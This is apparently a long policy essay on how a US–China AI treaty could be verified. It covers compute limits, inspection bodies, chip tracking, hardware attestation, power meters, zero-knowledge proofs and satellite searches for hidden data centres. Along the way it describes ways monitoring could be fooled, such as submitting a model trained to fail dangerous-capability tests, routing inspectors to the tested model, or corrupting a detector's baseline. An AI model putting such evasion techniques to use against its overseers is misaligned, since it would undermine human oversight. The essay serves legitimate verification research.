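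A limit on chips would help enforce the limit on training. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s can do about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At full speed, they would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a small hidden cluster would be of little use for a banned training run.

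The compute thresholds would go out of date quickly if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer could match today's 10²⁴ FLOP model with 10²⁴ / 3ⁿ FLOP after *n* years. After four years, that is about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, barely above the level at which monitoring begins.

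Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that makes AI more capable or cheaper to train, as well as research into more efficient AI chips. National agencies would punish violations, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, and both countries could place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them. They acknowledge that it is much harder to keep track of a handful of people working on a new approach with ordinary computers.

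An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would set policy, pay the regular budget and appoint the head of a technical body. In an emergency, the head could change the compute limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. This emergency procedure is far quicker than the one for changing the chemical weapons annexes.

The draft's challenge inspections have a serious weakness. Scher and colleagues modelled them on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reversed the voting rule, so an inspection needs the consent of every council member. If China asked to visit a suspicious American site, the United States could block the visit by voting no. A finding that either country has broken the agreement also needs every member's consent.

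Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by having both countries run their own intelligence efforts and giving them access to everything the technical body learns. A state with credible evidence of a violation could also take "protective actions" without the council's prior approval, including sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes. This still leaves too few options between a refused visit and an attack on a data centre. The obvious fix is to let an inspection go ahead at either country's request. The draft already limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each country, which would prevent harassment.

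Scher and colleagues admit that their plan would mean giving up the American lead in AI and some of the technology's benefits, and that it would risk leaking secrets. They also acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for it. They suggest building up to it through steps with smaller drawbacks, starting with transparency.

This is how their coalition compares with the Venice scheme and the IAEA:

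| | Venice scheme | IAEA | US–China coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who belongs | States, through their safety authorities | About 180 states | Any state that accepts the limits |
| Who decides | Not specified | A board of 35, usually by majority | The United States and China, which must agree |
| Who inspects | National authorities and independent auditors | The agency's staff | Mainly American and Chinese inspectors |
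| Who pays | Not specified | All members | Members of the Executive Council |

### How much power the body needs

The body's powers should depend partly on what the two leading states want. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, Just Security, 2026) argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. Its sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Just Security, 2026), proposes constraints that states can verify and report on, with independent audits.

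If each government prefers restraint by both sides to any other outcome, the main obstacle is fear that the other side is cheating. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and a body that reliably reported whether each side was complying might be enough. If each government would rather race ahead while its rival holds back, the situation is a prisoner's dilemma. Reliable reporting is then not enough, and the body or its members must also penalize cheating.

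Each government has to guess whether the other wants to lead in AI more than it fears a race. A body with only reporting powers would be cheaper to set up, but it would be a poor choice if either government did want the lead more.

Independent audits also require auditors whom both governments accept. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by having the two rivals inspect each other. That gives each side evidence it can trust, but other countries would have to rely on two interested parties. Auditors from other states could reassure them, but few states have people who can test a frontier model.

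Any verifying body will need specific claims to check. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), whose researchers include Chinese and Western scholars, examines how to turn broad goals into concrete claims that another country can verify. The paper stresses that the methods vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries accept will take more research, testing and discussion with officials and companies. This is a reason to give a new body a few narrow claims to check before giving it a long list of red lines.

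### What existing organisations can do

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and write a yearly summary of the evidence on AI's opportunities and risks. It issued a report in June 2026. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in July 2026, is where governments and others discuss such evidence.

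Neither body can verify anything. Their mandates cover only non-military AI and give them no right to enter a data centre or test a closed model. The panel's reports must also be "non-prescriptive", so it can't set red lines. It could still help a verification body by summarising which dangerous abilities models have or may soon have, much as the UN's climate panel assesses the science without policing countries' emissions.

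Twenty-nine countries signed a treaty on 16 July 2026 to establish the organisation China had proposed, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), as Stan reported in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026). Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names China, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the founders. WAICO will be an independent intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai. Its aims are cooperation, global governance and AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair".

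Unlike the UN panel, WAICO will have its own treaty and member states, which could in principle agree to let it receive declarations or send inspectors. But the aims Xinhua reports do not include inspection, and China is the only founder it names that has leading AI developers. American companies would be very unlikely to open their laboratories to inspectors from an organisation that China founded and hosts. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, notes that some American policy circles see WAICO as China's response to Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on AI supply chains. Two rival groups could each certify their own members' models, which would not solve the verification problem.

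The network of AI safety institutes has the technical skill that the UN bodies and WAICO lack, but China is not a member and the network's guidance is not binding. For now, the people who can test a frontier model, the governments that would need to trust the result, and the authority to demand access are in different organisations.

### Should every state have a seat?

At the conference where China announced WAICO's creation, UN secretary-general António Guterres argued that "Every nation needs a seat at the table", as Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports. The reasons for including every country are practical as well as moral. A company could escape the rules by training its models in a country that had not joined. Governments that had no say in the rules would also have less reason to enforce them, especially if the rules seemed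 designed to protect the AI leaders' advantage.

Shared benefits can help persuade states that have no frontier developers to join. Under the NPT, states that give up nuclear weapons keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology. An AI agreement could offer its members computing power, help with testing or access to approved models. Scher and colleagues also propose penalizing states outside their coalition by cutting off their access to AI chips.

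The case for a small group is that it can move faster and keep secrets. A full report on the Zero Energy test would be useful to any government that wanted to break into a company's network, and 190 governments are more likely to leak it than two. A small group also has fewer members that can block a decision. If every member must accept a rule, and each independently has a 5% chance of refusing, the chance that all of them accept is about 90% for two members, 17% for 35, and one in 20,000 for all 193 members of the UN.

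The arithmetic assumes that governments decide independently, which real governments do not. It is also an argument against requiring unanimity more than against a large membership. If 35 members could adopt the same rule by majority vote, it would almost certainly pass. The OPCW, which has 193 members, gave its staff new powers over Russia's objections. But the United States and China are unlikely to join a body in which other states can outvote them on their most valuable technology.

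So far the United States and China have preferred to deal with each other directly. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*. These steps are useful but fall far short of verification. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* warns that rivalry over chips, talent and military uses makes any such talks vulnerable to concerns about access and each side's intentions. A global body would face the same mistrust, as well as American opposition. In September 2025 an American official told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, as China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China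 Cooperation* reports.

A body could admit every state without giving all of them the same role. If it filled its board as the IAEA does, the leading AI powers would have guaranteed seats and the full membership would elect the rest. Every member could learn whether a state had complied, while only a few cleared inspectors saw the test itself. Smaller states would then have to accept verdicts without seeing all the evidence, which would be easier if some of the inspectors came from smaller states.

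Membership also has to cover Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips but is not a member of the UN. Scher and colleagues point to a nuclear precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits IAEA inspectors under an arrangement with the agency and the United States. A similar arrangement could cover Taiwan's chip factories without settling whether Taiwan is a state, though China would have to tolerate the arrangement.

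Argentina and Brazil combine mutual inspection with inspection by a global body. Each had run a nuclear programme that worried the other, and in 1991 they set up a joint agency under which Brazilian inspectors visit Argentine sites and Argentine inspectors visit Brazilian ones. The IAEA also inspects both countries under an agreement with the two governments and their agency. The United States and China could likewise inspect each other's data centres, while a wider international body checked enough of the same sites to tell everyone else whether the two were keeping to the red lines.

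## Checking declared AI development without exposing secrets

American inspectors in a Chinese data centre could count the racks of chips and read the electricity meter, but they could not see what the chips were computing. To find out, they would want the model weights, the training data and the code. The host would refuse because these are the most valuable things in the building, and an American host would refuse Chinese inspectors for the same reason.

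Inspectors only need to know whether a statement about the secrets is true. Lawfare describes techniques that let one country run an agreed program on its private data and show the other only the result, while the other can still be certain that the right program ran on the right data. This is difficult to do for very large models, on chips that at least one of the countries doesn't trust.

### From a goal to a claim

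A verification program can check specific claims about a country's AI development, but not whether the country is developing AI responsibly. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives three examples of claims that outsiders could test. Amodo is a hardware engineering firm that builds verification tools, so it has an interest in their use. The table pairs each claim with a goal it might serve.

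| Goal | Claim an inspector could check |
|---|---|
| Nobody trains a stronger model during a pause | These chips only run existing models (known as inference) and do no training |
| Only tested models help with AI research | The model on these servers is the one that passed the agreed tests |
| No model learns from forbidden data | This training run is using the agreed code and data |

Each claim could be true without its goal being met. A company that trains nothing in one building might be training in another, and the agreed data might still teach a model something dangerous. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that inspectors could establish that a model scored below some level on a test, but governments would still need a separate analysis of whether that level addresses the danger. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About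 AI Development* (2025) considers limits on training compute rather than approval of safety cases, because the science of AI safety is too undeveloped for such approval.

Showing that something happened is also much easier than showing that nothing else did. One signed record can show that a developer ran a test. To show that the developer trained no other model, inspectors have to account for everything its known chips did and find out whether it has others. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) counts this unequal burden of proof among the main challenges.

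### Following one claim

A developer might declare that a particular model, identified by a fingerprint, passed an agreed test before release. To make the fingerprint, the developer runs the file of weights through a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string, typically of 256 bits. Changing even one weight produces a completely different string. Nobody knows how to recover the weights from the string, or how to make a second file with the same string. The developer can therefore share the fingerprint without revealing the model, and cannot later substitute a different model.

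The fingerprint identifies a file, but it doesn't show that the file holds the company's best model. A developer could submit a weaker model, or one it had trained to fail at dangerous tasks. It could also remove the model's safeguards after the test, and the weights would still match. The fingerprint should therefore also cover the safeguards, instructions and tools. But even a small update, such as compressing the weights to save money, produces a new fingerprint, so somebody has to decide which updates need a new test.

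The test then runs on a machine that both sides trust, using a program both have read in advance. The developer supplies encrypted weights and the testers supply encrypted questions, so neither side sees the other's secrets. The machine computes the fingerprint itself, which stops the developer from naming one model and testing another. Someone who broke into the machine could change the score, or read the questions and train the next model on them. Even a secure machine cannot ensure that the questions will detect a dangerous model.

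The testers might cheat too, by using their questions to extract the developer's secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest letting the machine release very little, perhaps only "pass" or "fail". A model with 100 billion weights of 16 bits each contains 1.6 trillion bits, and a pass or fail reveals at most one. But such a short result also hides mistakes in the test. The institutes that tested Llama in 2024 found their mistakes by reading one another's code and logs. Rivals could debug the test on a public model first, with full logs, and restrict the output only when they test the secret one.

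Next, the machine signs a record of the fingerprint, the testing program, the result and the date, using a secret key stored in its hardware. Anyone who extracts that key can sign for a test that never took place. A developer could also repeat the test until the model passed by luck, and show only that result. To prevent this, the inspectors could issue a new random number for each attempt, require the record to include it, and ask the developer to account for every number issued.

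After release, spot checks confirm that the deployed model is the tested one. The company can record its models' answers as they are produced and give inspectors hashes of the records, after which the inspectors choose which answers to check. This works better than sending a few questions to the public product, because a dishonest company might recognise inspectors from their questions or internet addresses and route them to the tested model. Questioning the public product also reveals nothing about models that the company uses only internally.

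*TOPLOC* proposes one such check. The provider stores a compact fingerprint of the model's internal calculations for each answer, and a checker compares it with a fresh run. In the paper's own tests, the method detected every change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, with no false alarms. A provider could still cheat by leaving some answers out of the records. To catch that, inspectors need an independent estimate of how much work the chips did.

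### Three approaches and six layers

The Safe AI Forum's paper by Shih and colleagues discusses three complementary approaches to verification, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. To check the claim about the tested model, oversight would use auditors who read records and question staff. Proof would use evidence that an outsider can check by calculation. Infrastructure would use hardware in the data centre that records or restricts what the chips do. The approaches differ mostly in what the inspector has to trust: the auditors and the people they question, the mathematics and the software that implements it, or the hardware manufacturers.

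Baker and colleagues divide the field more finely, into six layers. Their report draws on a literature review and 18 expert interviews. It covers AI work that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months, and mostly excludes cases like someone running a single stolen copy of a model.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips log what they run, for confidential analysis | Inspectors have to trust the supplier, and insecure chips may need replacing |
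| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
| Analogue sensors | Meters estimate how much computing took place, and inspectors re-run some of the declared work | Technical problems remain, and the re-runs probably need separate trusted computers |
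| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | A few loyal accomplices may all keep quiet |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | People may lie without getting caught |
| National intelligence | Each state gathers evidence about the other | Other countries find it hard to confirm |

Each layer should, in principle, be able to check on its own that declared work is what the host claims, that this work obeys the rules, that declared data centres do no other work, and that there are no hidden data centres. A cheating state will exploit whichever check is weakest. If a layer catches 90% of the first three kinds of violation but only 20% of hidden data centres, the state will build a hidden data centre, so the layer's effective detection rate is 20%.

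Adding layers helps because a cheat has to escape all of them. If six layers each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, and they failed independently, the chance of escaping all six would be 1 in 64, or under 2%. But if one team of engineers could defeat the three technical layers together, those three would count as one, leaving four layers in effect, and the chance of escape would rise to about 6%.

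Baker and colleagues expect the personnel-based layers to provide some assurance with little preparation, but a determined state could probably get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress.

### Chips that report on themselves

Confidential computing hardware hides a program's data from the machine's operator while the program runs, and can attest which program ran. It could serve as the trusted machine for the agreed test. A related feature, secure boot, lets a chip start only with approved system software, and that software could log the chip's work.

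Both features already exist. Baker and colleagues list Nvidia, Huawei, Google and the British chip designer Graphcore among the companies that have built or announced versions of confidential computing. The UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot of confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy technology. Verifying the claim about a tested model is therefore feasible when both parties are friendly.

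Confidential computing is harder to rely on between rivals. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists who advise the UN, warns that the confidentiality is unlikely to withstand every attack a state could mount. The technology was developed largely to protect customers from the cloud company that runs their programs, but a government that wants to forge a test result owns the building where the chips are kept, can take a chip to a laboratory, and may spend months extracting its key. Baker and colleagues also expect that attackers could hack current versions.

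China would also worry that chips from Nvidia, an American company, had a hidden backdoor that let the US government read Chinese weights or forge results. The US government would have the same worry about Huawei. One proposed remedy is an open design for the security parts of the chip, which experts from both countries could study and then compare with scans of finished chips. Baker and colleagues list this comparison as an unsolved research problem, and leading chipmakers would also have to adopt the design.

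Inspectors could also visit at random to check for tampering, provided that tampering leaves clear signs on the chips. Designing chips this way would be far easier than making them impossible to tamper with.

The verifier might be able to take over the manufacturer's power to approve a chip's software. China might prefer an international body to Nvidia in that role. But whoever decides which software may start can also prevent the chip from starting, and few governments would give outsiders the power to shut down their entire AI industry. Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any use of verification tools for enforcement. This reduces the danger of abuse, though a host would still have to believe that nobody could bypass the joint approval.

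### Taps and meters

External devices remove the need to trust a chip's own records of its work. A network tap copies the data that chips exchange while they work on a model together. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a system that uses taps to capture records, hashes them immediately so that the host can't alter them later, and sends a random sample to an isolated computer for checking. The records can show which chip did a particular calculation and when. Because a separate computer does the checking, the device in the data centre can be fairly simple, which makes it easier for two governments that distrust each other to examine.

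Amodo is building a pilot with network taps and recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, is testing verification methods on H100 servers. A government-funded team tries to defeat these methods and publishes the failures as well as the successes, which is the right way to test equipment for use between rivals. But a pilot on a few racks does not show how well the devices would work in a data centre with 100,000 chips, and taps miss work that a chip does without exchanging data.

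Meters reveal less, but they are easier to install. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026) describes an experiment with a sensor that fits around a power cable. The sensor recorded a chip's current for 23.4 hours while the chip was idle, running models or training them. Kimpson fitted a detector to data from permitted work only, so that it would flag anything unfamiliar, and then tried five ways of disguising forbidden training. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows in which training took place. It caught all 188 episodes of training interleaved with permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

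One false alarm every 8.8 hours is tolerable for a single chip. If each chip in a data centre with 100,000 of them had its own detector with the same error rate, inspectors would get about 11,000 false alarms an hour. They could ignore alarms unless thousands of chips raised them at once, as would happen during a large training run. The host might then spread the forbidden work thinly to avoid detection.

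A worse weakness is that the operator could secretly train a model while recording the "permitted" work used as a reference. The detector would then treat training as normal and can miss it afterwards without any sign of a fault. Inspectors would have to supervise the recording, and probably repeat it whenever the chips or their software changed.

Inspectors can also use meters to estimate the total computing that a site did, then subtract the declared work. A site with 100,000 H100 chips, each doing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would perform about 7.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days at full speed. If the estimate could be wrong by 5%, the site could hide 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost forty times the threshold in the redrafted replication rule. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that meters cannot show what a chip is computing, so they would mainly help inspectors decide where to look more closely.

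### Re-running part of a training run

Inspectors can check a claim about training by repeating some of the work. During the run, the developer saves a snapshot of the weights at regular intervals. It hands over hashes of the snapshots and of the data used between them. Later, the inspectors choose some intervals at random. For each one, a trusted computer starts from the snapshot at the beginning of the interval, repeats the training with the declared code and data, and checks whether the result matches the next snapshot.

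Inspectors can reduce the computing needed by re-running only a random sample of the training intervals. If a developer secretly used forbidden data in 50 of a run's 1,000 intervals, re-running 60 gives inspectors about a 96% chance of catching at least one of those 50. This uses 6% of the original training compute, which for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take 1,000 H100s about a week at full speed. If the developer cheated in only five intervals, the chance of catching it falls to 27%. The method is therefore much better at confirming how a developer did most of a training run than at finding a small amount of forbidden data.

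Honest re-runs may not match exactly, because chips can add numbers in a different order and round them differently. Inspectors have to accept small differences or require software that gives the same result each time. A cheat could try to hide changes within the permitted differences, or design code and data that pass the re-run but misrepresent the original training. Baker and colleagues list tests for such tricks among open research problems.

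Re-running also requires a computer that can read the developer's weights, data and code. A proof that hides all three would remove that risk.

### Proofs that reveal nothing else

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a system in which a company commits to a model and then proves that a particular answer came from it. Anthropic built the prototype, FlashProve, with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights but uses about 17 billion of them for each token. Pogorelec (2026) reports the measured overhead in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

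| Task | Cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | 39 minutes, once per model |
| Proving an answer | About 72 times the normal cost per chip, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested |
| Sending the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens | 18.78 megabytes |
| Checking that proof | About 17 seconds on 24 processor threads |

Earlier in 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* described the best such proofs as thousands of times slower than running the model. FlashProve greatly reduces that overhead, but no company would prove every answer at 72 times the cost.

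Random sampling keeps the computing and time required manageable. To prove that 3,000 answers out of a billion came from the declared model, a company would need about as much extra computing as 216,000 ordinary answers take, an increase of 0.02%. Inspectors could check the proofs in about 14 hours. If the company had secretly used another model for one answer in every thousand, they would have a 95% chance of catching it. The company must commit to all its answers before it learns which ones the inspectors want, because otherwise it could prepare honest answers for the sample alone.

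The prototype still needs auditing. The team proved its protocol sound in Lean, a proof assistant, but Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version of the protocol and the running code all match. Even a perfect proof would show only that a particular model gave a particular answer. It would not rule out another model running on the next rack, or show which data the developer used for training.

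This limits which agreements such proofs could support. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, argues against putting most technical and political effort into checks on inference. Those checks suit a complete pause on training, because inspectors only have to confirm that the chips run permitted models. Checking training is harder, but it would let some training continue. Most of the red lines would leave ordinary training legal, so at least some of them will probably need the harder checks.

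### A data centre that both sides guard

The simplest way to avoid trusting the host's machines is to use different ones. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests neutral data centres, which the parties would build and physically secure together. Oxford's *Verification for International AI Governance* describes a similar scheme that combines special-purpose devices in ordinary data centres with one mutually verified centre for confidential computations. The two sides would have to examine only a small number of chips closely. They could pick these at random from a large shipment and take some apart.

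Such a centre would suit the agreed test, since testing a model takes far less computing than training one. It could also re-run samples of training. But the developer would have to send its weights to a facility that its rival helped to build, and a single theft could expose the whole model. Baker and colleagues describe clusters that take in a lot of information but release only a little, such as a verdict on compliance. The machines would not be connected to the internet, and both sides would confirm that nobody had removed a storage device.

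The location would be a delicate question, because whichever government controlled the territory could seize the building. One option is to have a centre in the United States and another in China, each with guards from both countries, so that neither country's model weights would ever leave its territory. This would cost more than a single centre in a neutral country, but developers would not have to send their weights abroad, which is the part of the arrangement they would fear most.

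### Asking the people who did the work

Whistleblower programmes and interviews don't require new technology. Employees could report violations confidentially to inspectors. Their reports would be limited to the agreed rules so that they didn't hand over unrelated secrets. Interviewers could ask engineers separately what a cluster had been used for and compare their answers with its declared work.

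The chance that someone reports a forbidden training run depends on how many people know about it. If 200 people knew, and each independently had a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 87%. With ten people it would be about 10%. A government running a secret project can choose loyal staff, watch them closely and threaten their families, so the real figures could be far lower. As AI does more of the research, fewer people may need to know.

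Baker and colleagues examine ways to protect whistleblowers from a state that wants to silence them. Safe passage abroad might help, but the inspected state would have to let inspectors meet its staff in private, and would fear that the inspectors were recruiting spies. Better lie detectors might make interviews more useful, but a government could also use them on dissidents.

### Inspectors as spies

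The most informative checks are also the most useful to a spy. A network tap captures the data that pass between chips during training, which could help a rival copy the model. Even the location of a data centre or its total computing power may reveal something about military plans. The UN Scientific Advisory Board calls this the "transparency-security tradeoff" and expects it to cause significant resistance.

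Baker and colleagues argue that a list of data centres is of less direct use to a rival than model weights or algorithms. The United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear bases were, though those sites were obvious targets. States might therefore declare their sites and chips openly, and reserve methods that protect secrets for checking what the chips compute.

Such methods have also drawn interest in China. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University's security centre, Dong wants scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere to develop independent checks that don't expose weights or trade secrets. Shared research would help both sides trust the tools, although each would still want to build or inspect its own copy.

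### How long it would take to build

The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that some experts think checks built into hardware could reach production at scale in two years, for tens of millions of dollars, while others think hardware checks strong enough for use between states are impossible. The board expects sophisticated on-chip checks to take a few years to develop and to reach a large enough share of the world's chips. In the meantime, it suggests starting with declarations and with audit trails that are hard to falsify.

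Retrofitting would take a lot of labour even if the devices worked. If fitting and sealing a sensor took half an hour per chip, a site with 100,000 chips would need 50,000 hours of work, or about 25 people for a year. Fitting one sensor to each rack would be quicker but give a less precise reading. Either way, the host would want to know that the work would not damage its machines, and inspectors would have to return to check the seals.

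*Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that the technical tools are not ready to deploy. If governments agreed to pause training today, they would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres reopen for permitted work, which would make the agreement much cheaper to keep.

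*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recommends building an incomplete system before there is the political will for a full one. Governments would establish the legal powers and precedents early and could then close the gaps quickly. It also calls for affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets. It concludes that with such preparation, the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors managed.

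Some people in the AI industry want this preparation. IFP, an American think tank, notes that more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. IFP recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and that countries with national AI institutes develop the technical capacity together.

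## Finding AI development that a state has not declared

A state training a forbidden model at an undeclared site would need chips, electricity, cooling and staff, all of which leave traces. How easy the traces are to find depends mostly on the size of the training run.

### How large a hidden training run would be

Suppose that a chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, and that training uses 40% of that speed because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. In 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, one chip does:

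10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP therefore takes about 32,000 chips. Each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, so together they draw about 45 megawatts (MW). Nvidia's newer B200 is about 2.25 times as fast and draws perhaps 2 kilowatts.

| Size of run | H100s for 90 days | Power | B200s for 90 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,000 | 45 MW | 14,000 | 29 MW |
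| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,200 | 4.5 MW | 1,400 | 2.9 MW |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 320 | 0.45 MW | 140 | 0.3 MW |

The largest of these runs needs an industrial site with its own substation, while the smallest needs about 40 servers of eight H100s each, which fit in one room. A state could also use fewer chips and less power by taking longer. Over a year, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes only about 8,000 H100s and 11 MW.

The treaty's compute threshold therefore largely determines whether cheating is feasible. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) found four proposals that would ban training above a fixed size. One sets the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take about 320,000 H100s and 450 MW, which would be very hard to hide. The 10²⁷ limit would therefore be the easiest to police, but it would also permit the most powerful models.

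### Counting chips

Only a few companies can make the best AI chips, so in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart advise governments to track chips from the factory onwards rather than rely on finding secret data centres. They count fewer than 20 relevant factories. Inspectors would record each new chip, follow it to a declared data centre, and later check that a random sample of the chips was still there. Cameras could watch for removals between visits.

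A secret AI chip factory seems unlikely for now, because few companies can supply what it would make or need. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the special memory that AI chips use, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this concentration to last for the next few years. Inspectors would still need access to factories in China, which makes some of its own AI chips.

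Chips that companies have already sold are harder to account for. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work would leave about a million unaccounted for. If those were all as fast as H100s, they could do about thirty runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at the same time. One run needs only 0.16% of the world's chips, so even a registry that covered 99.8% of them could miss enough for a run.

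A trusted server could also check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within one millisecond means that the chip is less than 150 kilometres away. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, suggests that the US government could require foreign owners to prove periodically that their chips are not in China. The same technique could help verify a treaty, but it has the same weakness as signed test records, because a stolen key would let another device answer for the chip. Scher and Thiergart expect sufficiently secure chips to take at least two years.

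The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario in which humanity delays superintelligence until 2040. A supplement to it estimates that if China began a year before a deal, it could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. Today that would be roughly 20,000 to 280,000 chips. With 20,000 chips, China could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about five months, and with 280,000, in about ten days.

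The plan's defenders reply that about 99% of AI computing power is in large data centres that states could declare, and that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open projects, as Rodriguez and Cox put it in a summary. This is a good answer if the danger is that a covert project will overtake the open ones, but a poor one for a red line against AI help with biological weapons, because a model well behind the frontier could cross that line.

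If every new chip goes to a monitored site, a hidden stock can only shrink as chips fail, and it falls further behind the monitored stock each year. The hard search is therefore at the start of the treaty, for chips that disappeared before it began.

### Looking for buildings and power lines

Large data centres are easy to recognise from above. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes signs such as substations, rows of backup generators and clusters of cooling towers with large round fans. Warehouses can be as big, but they have loading bays instead. Repeated images also show construction in progress, which is useful because building a large site takes much longer than a 90-day training run. At sites in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis, Tennessee, the images did not always match what the companies had announced.

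Satellite images do not show the chips inside a building, and small data centres in ordinary buildings are hard to identify. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit for detection at around 10 MW. Above that size, a data centre usually has cooling towers, which look odd on a small building. At 1 MW it can use rooftop chillers like those on hospitals and hotels, and at 0.1 MW it fits in a 12-metre container. In one test, an automated classifier found every data centre above 10 MW but missed all four below it.

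By that standard, satellites should spot a 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP but probably not one of 10²⁵. The 10 MW figure comes from a single public study that included very few small sites, and intelligence agencies may do better. The figure also applies only if nobody is trying to hide the sites. If a state is trying to hide them, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

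*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) considers whether a state could hide a cluster of 100,000 H100s on the seabed. Power and cooling would be manageable, and satellites would probably not detect the heat except in shallow, calm water. Repairs would be the main difficulty. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, and many common faults in such clusters require someone to unplug and clean a part by hand. The builders would also need submarine-grade shipyards and one of the perhaps 20 to 30 ships that can lay power cables. Teague and colleagues conclude that a cheating state would more likely build underground or disguise a data centre as a factory.

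Electricity records could expose an AI data centre disguised as an office, because a data centre draws nearly the same power day and night and an office does not. But cryptocurrency mines and many factories also run around the clock, and the suspected state controls its own grid records. Scher and Thiergart note that 5,000 H100s need about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes, which is probably too little to stand out. A state could also avoid the grid by using reactors like those on naval ships. The US Navy has at least 100, each able to supply tens of megawatts or more.

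Public searches miss a lot even in an open country. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that many data centres under 100 MW may escape notice and could together hold a significant share of AI computing power.

### Informants, intelligence and surprise visits

Below 10 MW, the search depends much more on people. Engineers, builders, electricians and customs officers might all report a hidden run. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) recommends strong incentives for whistleblowers and suggests looking for covert hiring and chip rentals in financial records. Intelligence agencies could also identify the people most likely to do forbidden research and find out what they are working on.

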